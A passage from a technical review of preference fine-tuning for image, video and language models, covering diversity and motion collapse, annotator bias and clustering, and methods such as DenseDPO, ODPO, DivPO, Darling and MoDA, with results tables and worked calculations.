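They then had the trained model begin removing the noise and the original model finish. Switching halfway made little difference to the final image, so the early steps had already determined most of what training changed. Those steps set broad features such as the shape of a face, while later ones add details such as skin texture. They therefore trained the model from partly noised images, which leaves the broad features mostly alone. One version kept an effective number of 9.9 but raised the aesthetic score by only 0.07. Another, which chose its starting step automatically, kept 9.6 and raised the score by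 0.30, about two-thirds of the ordinary method's gain.

In *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) also found that early steps matter. Their method, SQDF, gives less weight to early steps. Without this weighting, the final aesthetic score was higher, but the images matched their prompts less well and became more alike.

The researchers distinguish between two failures. In "semantic collapse", images lose recognisable content or stop matching the prompt, which the researchers detect with reward models that score the match. In "diversity collapse", images become too similar, which they measure with LPIPS and DreamSim. The results below come from Stable Diffusion 1.5, trained to raise an aesthetic score with a limited number of score queries for each method.

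| Method | Aesthetic score | Match to prompt | LPIPS variety | DreamSim variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty | 6.63 | −1.35 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| SEIKO, an earlier method | 7.80 | −1.69 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| SQDF | 7.87 | 1.14 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

The first method's images were almost as varied as SQDF's, as measured by LPIPS, but matched their prompts far worse. LPIPS alone would not have revealed this bigger problem. All three methods penalised KL divergence, so a penalty wasn't enough to prevent either failure. The results are averages of three runs, and the first method's match to the prompt varied a lot between runs.

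### Why trained video models move less

Preference fine-tuning can make a video model produce less movement even when nobody prefers still videos. *DenseDPO* (Wu, Kag and colleagues, 2025) traces this to how developers build preference pairs. Current models make slow clips well, but their fast clips often have distorted limbs or flicker. Developers usually generate the two clips in a pair from separate random noise, so one may be clean but nearly still while the other has the requested movement and visible faults. Annotators tend to choose the clean clip, so the preferred clips move less than the rejected ones, and DPO trains the model to produce less movement. Wu and colleagues compare this to the preference for longer answers in text.

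The experiment started with 30,000 pairs of five-second clips, and about 10,000 remained after ties were removed. DPO on these pairs almost doubled the visual quality score but cut the movement score by 21%. The paper also notes the same loss of movement in earlier work on two other video models.

Their first remedy was to make both clips in a pair move alike. They took a real video x, added two different samples of random noise ε, and had the model clean up each result:

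noisy video = (1 − η)x + ηε

When η is between 0.65 and 0.8, both clips in a pair keep the overall movement of the real video but can differ in details such as hands and faces. Annotators then mainly compare the faults. This method restored most of the movement, but quality and match to the text were lower than with ordinary DPO. Wu and colleagues attribute this partly to the pairs being less varied, because their clips are so alike.

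The full method, DenseDPO, adds a separate label for each second of video. In more than 60% of the matched pairs, each clip was better for part of the time, a difference that a single label per pair would not record.

| Training | Pairs shown to annotators | Movement | Visual quality | Match to text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 0.680 | 0.192 | 0.770 |
| Ordinary DPO | 30,000 | 0.535 | 0.371 | 0.867 |
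| Matched movement, one label per clip | 30,000 | 0.652 | 0.341 | 0.843 |
| DenseDPO | 10,000 | 0.680 | 0.376 | 0.863 |

DenseDPO kept all the original movement and roughly matched ordinary DPO on the other two scores. On a second set of prompts, ordinary DPO lowered movement from 0.840 to 0.709, while DenseDPO raised it slightly to 0.858. An automatic judge gave these scores, but people who compared the clips also found more movement in DenseDPO's.

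DenseDPO used 10,000 pairs instead of 30,000, but labelling every second of them took about as long as labelling 30,000 pairs as whole clips. The method therefore needs less generated video, but about as much of the annotators' time. More of its pairs were also usable, since more than 80% had at least one second with a clear winner, while only about a third of the whole-clip comparisons had a clear winner.

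Wu and colleagues also varied the number and accuracy of the labels given to DenseDPO.

| Labels | Movement | Visual quality |
|---|---|---|
| Half as many | 0.655 | 0.305 |
| Standard | 0.680 | 0.376 |
| Twice as many | 0.682 | 0.395 |
| Standard, 20% reversed | 0.678 | 0.368 |
| Standard, 40% reversed | 0.668 | 0.250 |

Halving the number of labels reduced visual quality much more than movement, which stayed far above the 0.535 from ordinary DPO. The matched pairs therefore seem to preserve movement even with fewer labels. The researchers suggest that label quality matters more than quantity, because reversing 40% of the labels did more harm than removing half. But 40% is a severe amount of noise, and reversing 20% did less harm than removing half.

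Matching the movement doesn't remove every shortcut. When Wu and colleagues used a different η for each clip in a pair, annotators usually preferred the one closer to the real video. The training loss quickly became low, but the generated videos didn't improve. Wu and colleagues suspect that the model learned to recognise statistical traces of η. *Discriminator-Free Direct Preference Optimization for Video Diffusion* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2025) avoids human labels by treating real clips as preferred and edited copies as rejected, with edits such as reversing the clip, shuffling frames or adding noise. A reversed copy has as much movement as the original, so those pairs don't reward stillness, but a model might also learn to recognise these edits without improving its own videos.

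For *Diffusion-APO*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected a larger set of 72,000 human-labelled pairs to train models that rank videos, and they still had to correct for stillness. They attribute the problem to the generators, which often produce near-static clips because stillness hides faults. But they had also told annotators to focus on distortion and realism, which could favour still clips in the way Wu and colleagues describe.

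To counter the bias, the developers added 10,000 artificial pairs in which one clip was a slowed-down video and the other played at normal speed. The individual frames were equally good, so the ranking models had to learn to judge movement. After the full training process, the generator's score for movement rose from 52.9% to 57.5%. The developers didn't train a version without the artificial pairs, so the result doesn't show how much those pairs contributed. The decision to add them does suggest that the developers didn't expect 72,000 ordinary labels to solve the problem.

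### Small shares of Pick-a-Pic

Overfitting is a concern even with the largest image datasets. *Bridging SFT and DPO for Diffusion Model Alignment with Self-Sampling Preference Optimization* uses a very low learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁹, to help avoid it on Pick-a-Pic v2. Many pairs in that dataset share a prompt, so *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026) groups all the images for a prompt into one list instead of treating each pair as a separate example.

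Training on a small part of a preference dataset can work better than training on all of it. *Automated Filtering of Human Feedback Data for Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that selects less than 0.5% of Pick-a-Pic v2, or fewer than 5,000 pairs. The method ranks every pair by the sum of three scores: the gap between the two images' rewards, a language model's rating of the prompt, and how different the prompt is from its neighbours. It also limits how many pairs can share a prompt. People preferred images from a Stable Diffusion XL model trained on the selected pairs 17% more than those from a model trained on the full dataset, and training took less than 1% as much computing time.

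The rewards used to select the 5,000 pairs came from a model trained on the full dataset, so the selection drew on hundreds of thousands of other human choices. A developer who had collected only 5,000 pairs couldn't repeat this selection, so the result doesn't show that 5,000 labels are enough. *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (2025) trains on just 500 images with their prompts, but it also picks them from the full dataset, using an existing preference metric.

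Yang and colleagues found that most of the dataset's pairs had small reward gaps. The images in these pairs usually differed only in style, and another annotator might have chosen differently. In pairs with large gaps, one image often lacked something the prompt had asked for, such as a cat. Filtering for large gaps therefore leaves fewer pairs that record taste, which could reduce the pull toward a single style. Sheng and colleagues similarly got most of their improvement in human movement from pairs with a clear winner.

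Yang and colleagues measured the variety of the selected prompts but didn't report the variety of the generated images alongside their main results. Few image studies both change the number of human-labelled pairs and measure the variety of the outputs. DenseDPO compares different label counts for video, but it measures how much each clip moves rather than how much clips for the same prompt differ. Random subsets of Pick-a-Pic would show the effect of dataset size more clearly than filtered ones, because filtering changes the kind of pairs as well as their number.

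## Studies of the annotators: whose preferences a small dataset records

A preference label can reflect a habit that most people share, such as choosing the steadier of two video clips, a habit of the individual annotator, or one side of a question on which people disagree. With only one label per pair, nobody can tell which of these it reflects.

### A shared taste for familiar text

Psychologists have long found that people like things that are familiar and easy to take in. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested whether this affects preference labels, an effect they called typicality bias. They measured an answer's typicality by the probability a base language model assigned to it, since a base model has learned what text usually looks like.

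Annotators might choose typical answers only because those answers are more often correct. To allow for this, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, then fitted a Bradley–Terry model with the reward

r(x, y) = true quality + α · log p₀(y | x)

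where p₀ is the base model and α is the strength of the bias. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model, Llama 3.1 405B, and 0.65 with another, GLM 4.5, each with a margin of 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival had about a 59% chance of getting the higher helpfulness rating. Matching on correctness doesn't control for other qualities, though. A clearly written answer may be both more probable and better, so α may include some real quality.

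Zhang, Yu and colleagues also tested five base models on 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets. The models gave the preferred answer a higher probability in 52–62% of pairs. This is weaker evidence of bias because the researchers didn't match these pairs on correctness. GPT-4 had labelled one of the datasets, and its figures were 58–60%, similar to those for human labels, so replacing people with a language model may not avoid the problem.

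More labels would estimate α more precisely, but a perfect reward model would still contain it. Putting this reward into the exact solution of the penalised objective gives

p(y | x) ∝ p₀(y | x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(true quality / β)

The number of labels doesn't appear in the exponent. Suppose two jokes are equally good and the reference model generates one three times as often as the other. Without the bias, the optimal policy keeps that 3-to-1 ratio. With α at 0.57 and β at 0.1, the exponent is 6.7 and the ratio becomes about 1,600 to 1.

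That example probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers estimated α from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole answer. If both jokes are 100 tokens long, the same bias gives an exponent of about 1.06 and a ratio of 3.2 to 1. The evidence for a shared taste is fairly good, but it doesn't establish how much of the narrowing in real models comes from that taste.

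Prompting can recover some of the lost variety. When Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked models for several answers together with their probabilities, variety in creative writing was 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as with an ordinary request. Models that Dierking and colleagues trained on one-sided labels were harder to redirect, because they had become worse at recognising the other side.

### Habits of particular annotators

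The best-known evidence that models learn the habits of individual annotators comes from language-understanding datasets, not preference data. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied three datasets in which crowdworkers wrote the examples. The smallest, OpenBookQA, has 5,457 questions written by 84 people, and one person wrote 24% of the questions.

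They first trained the language model BERT to identify who wrote each example. For the five most productive authors in another dataset, CommonsenseQA, it scored between 0.76 and 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then trained BERT to answer the questions, leaving out all examples by a group of five less productive authors. For all five groups they tried on OpenBookQA, accuracy on the excluded authors' questions was 12 to 23 percentage points lower than on a random test set of the same size. Results on CommonsenseQA were mixed, and the largest dataset, with about 400,000 examples, showed little effect.

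Geva and colleagues tested whether the missing authors had simply written harder questions. They took the most productive authors one at a time and moved 10–30% of each author's examples into the training set. Accuracy on the author's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points in the two smaller datasets, so difficulty wasn't the main cause. But these authors wrote whole sentences, which reveal far more about a person than a choice between two outputs.

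A direct test on preference data found a much smaller gap. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT models, used labels from about 40 contractors. The researchers divided the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by people in their training groups and 69.6% of those made by the held-out group. About an eighth of their advantage over guessing, which would get 50%, was therefore lost on new people. A separate team that had supplied no training data also strongly preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the earlier GPT-3.

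These results are reassuring for a team of 40 annotators, but they don't show what happens with six. Each reward model learned from about 32 people, so one person's habits had limited influence. The contractors also all passed the same screening test and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room, which probably made their choices more alike. A developer with six annotators can run a similar test by leaving out one person at a time, if the dataset records who made each choice.

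Final evaluations also need people who did not label the training data. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) warns that using the same workforce for training and evaluation shows only that the model has learned to please that workforce, and rewards the model for exploiting quirks of the labelling process. In the movement study by Sheng and colleagues, graduate students both supplied the labels and judged the result, so their approval is weak evidence that animators or game players would agree.

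### When one person's judgements change

Annotators also disagree with themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for people who had rated nearly identical material more than once. They found 683 such cases in PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot answers, and in 136 of them the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated the same short greeting 10, 50 and 100. PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are, contains three pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording. A person's two ratings of a pair differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases. These results all come from ratings, and choices between two outputs may be more consistent.

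Random inconsistency averages out as labels accumulate, but inconsistency among the PluriHarms annotators was linked to lower harm ratings. The less consistent half gave ratings that were 13 points lower on average. Part of that difference may arise because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing them would produce a better reward model.

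Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people who label distressing material for long periods may come to favour responses that offer immediate emotional support, which could shift many annotators' judgements in the same direction. The paper proposes a way to test this hypothesis but reports no data of its own. Most of the evidence it cites on psychological strain comes from content moderation, and there is little direct evidence from people who compare model outputs.

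Suppose strained annotators supply 20% of the labels, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the supportive response. The overall preference then moves by 3 points, however many labels the developer collects. At β = 0.1, a move from 50% to 53% would lead the optimal policy to give the supportive response 3.3 times as often as an alternative that is equally likely under the reference model. To test for the effect, an auditor would compare each annotator's choices with how long they had been working and what they had recently seen, but public datasets rarely include that history.

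### What six people's labels reveal about everyone else

Survey researchers have a standard correction for answers that come in clusters. If each person supplies n of the N labels, the labels carry about as much information on the wider population as

N / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent labels. Here ρ (rho) is the within-person correlation, which measures how much more alike two labels from the same person are than two labels from different people.

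Suppose six people each supply 500 labels and ρ is 0.05. The divisor is 1 + 499 × 0.05, or 25.95, so the 3,000 labels are equivalent to about 116 independent ones. In the table, ρ stays at 0.05 while the number of people or labels changes.

| People | Labels from each | Total labels | Equivalent independent labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 500 | 3,000 | 116 |
| 6 | 5,000 | 30,000 | 120 |
| 60 | 50 | 3,000 | 870 |
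| 300 | 10 | 3,000 | 2,069 |
| 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 |

Collecting 30,000 labels instead of 3,000 from the same six people adds almost nothing, but spreading the 3,000 labels over 60 people makes them worth over seven times as much.

Even a correlation of 0.05 can matter when there are few annotators. Suppose the developer wants to know how often people choose the longer of two answers, and the average person does so half the time. If ρ is 0.05, individual rates typically differ from 50% by about 11 percentage points. The average of six people could easily be 4 or 5 points away from the population's, and more labels from the same six wouldn't correct that error.

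The value 0.05 is an assumption. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, who use the same formula for groups of workers with shared conditions, say that nobody has directly measured the correlation among annotators in preference training. In the six-person example, the labels would be equivalent to about 500 independent ones if ρ were 0.01, and to 59 if it were 0.1. The correlation depends on the question. Six people may be nearly as informative as 3,000 when judging whether a walking figure has fallen through the floor, because almost everyone can see that, but perhaps not when choosing between a lively walk and a restrained one.

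In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result for reward models. They derive an upper limit on the difference between a model's loss on its training labels and its expected loss across the population. More labels from the same annotators lower this limit, but it approaches zero only as the number of annotators grows. For a given total number of labels, the limit is lowest when each label comes from a newly sampled person. Recruiting and training thousands of people for one label each is seldom practical, but the result favours adding annotators over collecting more labels from existing ones.

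The correction applies only when the developer wants to know what a wider population prefers. If a game studio wants movements that suit its six art directors, their tastes are the target, so differences between them and the public aren't an error. Their 3,000 labels then count as roughly 3,000 pieces of evidence about how those six people choose. The model can still overfit to particular prompts and outputs.

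*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) offers a way to decide which case applies by distinguishing three roles for annotators. They may extend the designers' judgement to examples the designers have no time to check. They may provide evidence, either about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority to decide on the public's behalf, which Coyne argues requires a random or representative group. The art directors fit the first role. The clustering correction matters when annotators are meant to represent a community or the public.

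High agreement is a sensible goal when annotators are applying a studio's standards or checking facts, but annotators chosen to represent the public should disagree where the public is divided.

Comparisons can also cluster by prompt. The InstructGPT contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons. When the researchers shuffled these comparisons as separate examples, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Putting all the comparisons for a prompt into the same update stopped the overfitting. The formula above accounts only for clustering by person, so a dataset with few prompts may contain even less information than the table indicates.

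### Disagreement that one label hides

A dataset with thousands of annotators can still hide disagreement if each pair gets only one label. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined two datasets with several labels per pair. After setting aside cases in which every preference was slight, they found that annotators disagreed on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

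The researchers then read samples of the contested pairs to find out why people disagreed. Length was a factor in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Models often learn to favour long answers, but people evidently differ on how much detail they want. Other common causes were formatting and ambiguous prompts. Errors in the answers played a part in only 14% and 24% of cases respectively, so most of the disagreement reflected taste or interpretation.

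Next, they trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B and tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. The models favoured one answer about as strongly in pairs that people disagreed on as in pairs they agreed on. This happened even when the researchers trained on every individual label instead of the majority vote, which developers often use. On MultiPref, using every label cut the average confidence on agreed pairs from 79% to 67% but did not help the model distinguish them from contested pairs.

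Preference collapse can happen even when the reward is exact, and a reward model that overstates a narrow majority makes it worse. At β = 0.1, the optimal model turns a 60/40 split in people's preferences into a 98/2 split in its answers. If the reward model overstates the original split as 79/21, the less popular answer appears about once in 570,000 samples.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues had more success with a model that predicts a range of possible rewards for each answer instead of a single number. It scored 0.16 higher at telling contested pairs from agreed ones, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. But it learned from several people's labels on each pair, which most small datasets don't have. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) trains models of this kind on four datasets with repeated labels, and even the smallest has about 8,000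 pairs.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that when two annotators have different rewards, no method can always recover their average reward from pooled choices that don't record who made them, even with unlimited comparisons. Suppose the pooled labels favour A over B 73% of the time. Both annotators may have a reward gap of 1 between A and B, or one may have a gap of 10 and almost always choose A while the other slightly prefers B. The average gap is 1 in the first case and 4.9 in the second. Annotator identifiers would distinguish the two cases and take little effort to keep.

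When a dataset has only single labels, a developer can try to estimate how much people would disagree. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, asked the language model Llama 3 70B to judge each training pair ten times. They turned the results into a margin m, which is 1 if all ten judgements agree, 0.4 if they split 7 to 3, and 0 if they split evenly. The reward model's loss then becomes

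−log σ(r(x, w) − r(x, l) − m)

so training pushes the two rewards further apart when the judgements agree.

To test the method, three people estimated how many people out of ten would choose each answer in 150 pairs. For prompts with several good answers, the correlation between the reward model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63. For prompts with one correct answer, it stayed at 0.80. The gain was larger, from 0.25 to 0.38, on prompts with several good answers from datasets the model hadn't trained on, but that comparison used only 34 pairs. The estimates were also guesses about what other people would choose rather than counts of actual choices.

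Even with the margin, training still favours certainty about evenly split pairs. For these pairs m is 0, so the ordinary loss applies and keeps falling as the reward gap grows in favour of whichever answer the single annotator chose. The method works by giving agreed pairs more weight. At the start of training, they push the rewards apart about 1.5 times as strongly as evenly split pairs do. Ten samples from one language model may also agree more often than ten people would. In experiments by Dubois and colleagues, GPT-4's labels varied much less than human ones.

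Real repeated labels are more trustworthy, but they leave budget for fewer pairs. A budget of 3,000 labels covers 3,000 pairs once or 750 pairs four times. One compromise is to collect several labels for each pair in a random sample and a single label for each of the rest. The sample would show how often people disagree and on what kinds of output, but not which of the remaining pairs are contested.

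## Trials of regularisation and of ways to stretch small datasets

A developer who can't afford more labels can still change how a model learns from the existing ones. Early stopping, a KL penalty, IPO and LoRA limit how far the model moves from its starting point, whatever pairs it trains on. Other methods change how much each pair counts, which outputs go into a pair or what the reward favours, and one leaves the model's weights unchanged. Most trials of these methods used machine-generated labels, which are cheaper and more consistent than human ones.

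### Changing how strongly each pair counts

Ordinary DPO treats a near tie and a clear win alike. To separate them, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, subtract an offset from DPO's margin:

−log σ(margin − Δ), where Δ = α · log(score of preferred output − score of rejected output)

In ODPO, the scores come from people or from a classifier, and α sets the strength of the offset. With α = 1, a pair whose scores differ by d starts training with a gradient weight of d / (1 + d), whereas DPO starts every pair at 0.5. A score gap of 2 gives a weight of 0.67 and a gap of 0.1 gives 0.09, so close pairs count for much less. ODPO still pushes the margin toward infinity, because the loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

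Amini and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, using a sentiment classifier to label the pairs. The table gives the average probability that a review was positive and the KL divergence from the starting model, for β = 0.5.

| Pairs | Positive, DPO | Positive, ODPO | KL, DPO | KL, ODPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| 7,500 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 4.1 | 3.1 |
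| 10,000 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 32 | 19 |

ODPO did better at every size, but its lead in positive reviews was about the same with 5,000 pairs as with 10,000. DPO's KL divergence grew about eightyfold when the data doubled with β unchanged. A β that keeps a model close to its starting point on one dataset may therefore not do so on a larger one.

A second experiment, on reducing toxic text, gives better evidence that the offset helps when pairs are few. With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, DPO barely reduced toxicity, while ODPO cut it by almost half. With 10,000 pairs, DPO came much closer to ODPO. The last 1,000 pairs probably did not contain that much new information, so the training settings may partly explain the improvement.

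The only test with human scores used 20,000 Reddit posts whose summaries people had rated on a seven-point scale. GPT-4 preferred ODPO's summaries to DPO's in 48–62% of comparisons, depending on the sampling temperature, averaging 54%. Each figure comes from 100 posts, so most of these differences could be due to chance. The experiments measured quality and KL divergence but not variety. Sheng and colleagues' movement dataset would suit a smaller test because their annotators recorded how much better each preferred movement was.

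Label smoothing needs no scores. It assumes that each label has a small probability ε of being wrong:

−(1 − ε) log σ(margin) − ε log σ(−margin)

This loss has its minimum at a finite margin, log((1 − ε)/ε). If ε and β are both 0.1, the best log-ratio margin after a single label for A is 22, compared with 5 for IPO and no upper limit for DPO. With unlimited labels, 70% of them for A, the best margin is 6.6, compared with 8.5 for DPO. Smoothing therefore limits the error from one label, but that label can still push the margin to more than three times what it would be with unlimited labels. The case for smoothing here is mathematical. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists a smoothed version of DPO among methods for noisy labels but doesn't test it.

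Reward distillation, which Fisch and colleagues proposed, takes its target from a separate reward model. Training minimises

(r(w) − r(l) − margin)²

so the margin should settle at the difference between the two rewards. The developer can regularise the reward model to keep that difference finite and can also use it to score pairs that nobody has labelled. Fisch and colleagues found that distilling from several reward models made training more robust to shifts in the preference labels. But the method passes on the reward model's mistakes. The one that Sheng and colleagues trained on movement pairs overfitted too badly to be a good target.

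An offset can also correct for length. R-DPO assumes that length explains part of each preference, so it requires a smaller margin when the preferred answer is longer than its rival. Pang and colleagues compared released models trained on UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 pairs scored by language models. On a chat test that adjusts for length, Llama-3-8B won 6.9% of comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo when trained with R-DPO and 9.4% when trained with DPO. Mistral-7B won 6.0% with R-DPO and 5.1% with DPO, a difference small enough to be chance. These results give no clear reason to expect a gain from length correction.

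### Choosing which outputs to compare

Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO) keeps the DPO loss but changes how the preference pairs are chosen. The developer samples many answers to a prompt and scores them with a reward model. Suppose the scores run from 0.10 to 0.20. A threshold ρ (rho) of 30% puts answers scoring at least 0.17 in a good group and those scoring at most 0.13 in a poor group. DivPO uses the rarest good answer as the preferred one and the most common poor answer as the rejected one. Rarity can be measured by an answer's probability under the model, by how unusual its words are, or by a language model's judgement. With ρ at zero, the method pairs the best-scoring answer with the worst.

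The labels now reflect rarity as well as quality, so DPO learns to favour both, much as it learns to favour length when preferred answers are longer.

Lanchantin and colleagues first asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 10,000 times for a random person's first name, city of birth and occupation. The original model gave the name "Astrid" more than 10% of the time. In the results below, both training methods generated new pairs throughout training. The last column is the share of unique values multiplied by the number of valid outputs.

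| Model | Valid outputs | Unique values, as a share of valid outputs | Distinct values per attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.5% | 24.1% | about 1,100 |
| DPO | 100.0% | 8.5% | about 850 |
| DivPO | 99.8% | 54.1% | about 5,400 |

The paper's headline gain of 45.6% is a difference in percentage points, from 8.5% for DPO to 54.1% for DivPO, which is more than six times as high. The percentages overstate DPO's drop from the original model, because the original produced fewer than half as many valid outputs and unique values become harder to find as a sample grows. All valid outputs earned the same reward, so this task couldn't show whether variety lowers quality.

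For a story task, Lanchantin and colleagues generated 100 lists of five keywords for each of 5,000 story titles and built preference pairs from them. With ρ set to 30%, DivPO's keyword lists were 74.6% more varied than DPO's but scored 6.4% lower. They then gave the keywords to the original Llama model, which wrote full stories.

| Source of keywords | Distinct words in the stories | Quality score |
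|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 766 | 0.1609 |
| DPO | 708 | 0.1638 |
| DivPO, ρ = 10% | 737 | 0.1625 |
| DivPO, ρ = 20% | 784 | 0.1603 |
| DivPO, ρ = 30% | 814 | 0.1600 |
| DivPO, ρ = 50% | 921 | 0.1528 |

The advantage over DPO at 30% shrinks from 74.6% for keywords to 15% for stories. No setting beat the original model on both columns, so ρ mostly lets a developer choose how much quality to give up for variety. The count of distinct words also doesn't show whether the plots differed.

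The pairs came from 500,000 scored lists, so the dataset was larger than the figure of 5,000 titles suggests. A developer with 5,000 human labels would have to train a reward model on them, then rely on its scores for rare answers, which probably have the fewest examples in its training data.

Pairs can also differ in how clear the preference is. Pang and colleagues divided UltraFeedback into three groups by the gap between the two outputs' scores, then trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each group. Pairs with larger gaps produced better models. This agrees with the results for movement and images, and with Razin and colleagues' finding that similar outputs cause the largest falls in the preferred output's probability.

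Pang and colleagues argue against discarding the close pairs. Their method, MixDPO, sorts the pairs from clear to close and trains with DPO until it reaches the closest 7,387. It then switches to supervised training on those pairs' preferred answers.

| Llama-3-8B trained on UltraFeedback | Chat win rate, adjusted for length | Chat win rate | Win rate on harder prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 9.4% | 16.8% | 20.4% |
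| MixDPO | 14.4% | 36.7% | 16.6% |

MixDPO did worse on the harder prompts, although the paper describes its gains as consistent. It was also sensitive to the cut-off. When supervised training covered about half the dataset, the ordinary chat win rate fell to 2.6%, below the model's 10.2% before any preference training. On a smaller set of 7,000 machine-rated pairs, MixDPO won 20.6% of chat comparisons and DPO won 12.2%.

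Supervised training ignores the rejected answer, so these gains don't show that a slight preference is informative. The preferred answers may simply be good examples, and training on those from clear pairs might have worked just as well. With human labels, people's tastes may also differ on a close pair, and copying the chosen answer would then teach the model one annotator's taste.

### Rewarding variety directly

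Reinforcement learning can reward answers for differing from one another. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, multiply each answer's quality score by the share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning. If two of four jokes rely on the same pun, each of those two differs from only two of the other three, so its score is multiplied by 2/3. The other two jokes differ from all the rest and keep their full scores. A bad but unusual answer still gets a low score, because the multiplier can't exceed 1.

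A classifier trained on human judgements decides which answers mean the same thing. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. The model generated eight answers to each prompt, and an existing reward model scored their quality. The researchers compared their method, Darling, with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method that scores each answer against the others for the same prompt.

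| Model | Chat win rate, adjusted for length | Distinct kinds of answer per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| GRPO, quality only | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| DivPO | 43.5% | 4.34 |
| Darling | 55.2% | 5.49 |

Darling had the highest win rate and slightly more variety than the original model, while training for quality alone removed more than half the variety. However, the classifier used to reward variety in training learned from the same human judgements as the one used to count distinct answers in the test. Some of the measured gain in variety may therefore come from the model learning which answers such classifiers label as different.

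One published example suggests a drawback that the scores do not measure. A user asks for a single shop that sells leather wallets and says that no reasoning is needed. The original 70-billion-parameter Llama model answers "Amazon" all four times. The Darling version names three different shops in four answers, but adds an unwanted explanation each time.

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) tests a method called MoDA, which gives a model numbered roles such as "You are role 3". During training, six roles answer the same prompt, and each answer earns a variety reward based on how far its meaning is from that of the nearest other answer. Answers must first pass a quality threshold, which the researchers set for each prompt using five of the original model's answers. MoDA also penalises excessive length and switching languages, both of which can make answers look more varied than they are.

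The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 10,000 prompts. With the model's reasoning turned off, MoDA raised the average embedding distance between answers to new open-ended prompts from 0.13 to 0.48, compared with 0.27 for DivPO and about 0.2 for Darling. Average accuracy on seven general tests rose from 62.9% to 73.2% with MoDA. Darling left accuracy at 62.7% with its original training prompts and lowered it to 57.9% with MoDA's, so its success with Llama didn't fully carry over to Qwen.

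Removing parts of MoDA showed what the threshold contributes. Rewarding variety alone produced the most varied answers, but accuracy collapsed when the model used its roles. Adding the quality and variety scores together worked less well than the full method, because a low weight on variety made answers only modestly more varied and higher weights lowered accuracy when the model used its roles. Assigning roles without training gave much less variety than the full method.

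MoDA still traded quality for variety in some settings. With reasoning turned on, embedding distance on NoveltyBench rose from 0.26 to 0.80, but the quality score fell from 4.9 to 3.4. On a task that involved proposing new research papers, variety hardly changed. In one example, the original model answers a request for a well-received book with *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times. With MoDA's six roles, the model names six different books, but four of the titles contain "Night" or "Midnight". The roles also have to be in the prompt, so users who leave them out get the model's standard behaviour.

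### Adding pairs from weak models

Machine-made pairs can be useful even when no strong model writes the preferred answers. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025), the preferred answers come from a small model and the rejected ones from an even smaller model. With DPO, the model being trained learns from the difference between the two answers, so both can be worse than what it would write itself.

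In one experiment, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct initially wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. Supervised training on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, with almost every word becoming a heading, because the pairs favoured more headings without setting an upper limit.

Geng and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, on preference pairs for about 271,000 prompts. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the preferred answers and a 1.5-billion-parameter one wrote the rejected answers. Training raised the average score on 11 tests from 57.2 to 63.4. The original Tülu 3 preference data, which used much larger models and about $10,000 of GPT-4o labels, gave a score of 63.0. In 80.5% of pairs, GPT-4o also rated the larger model's answer as better.

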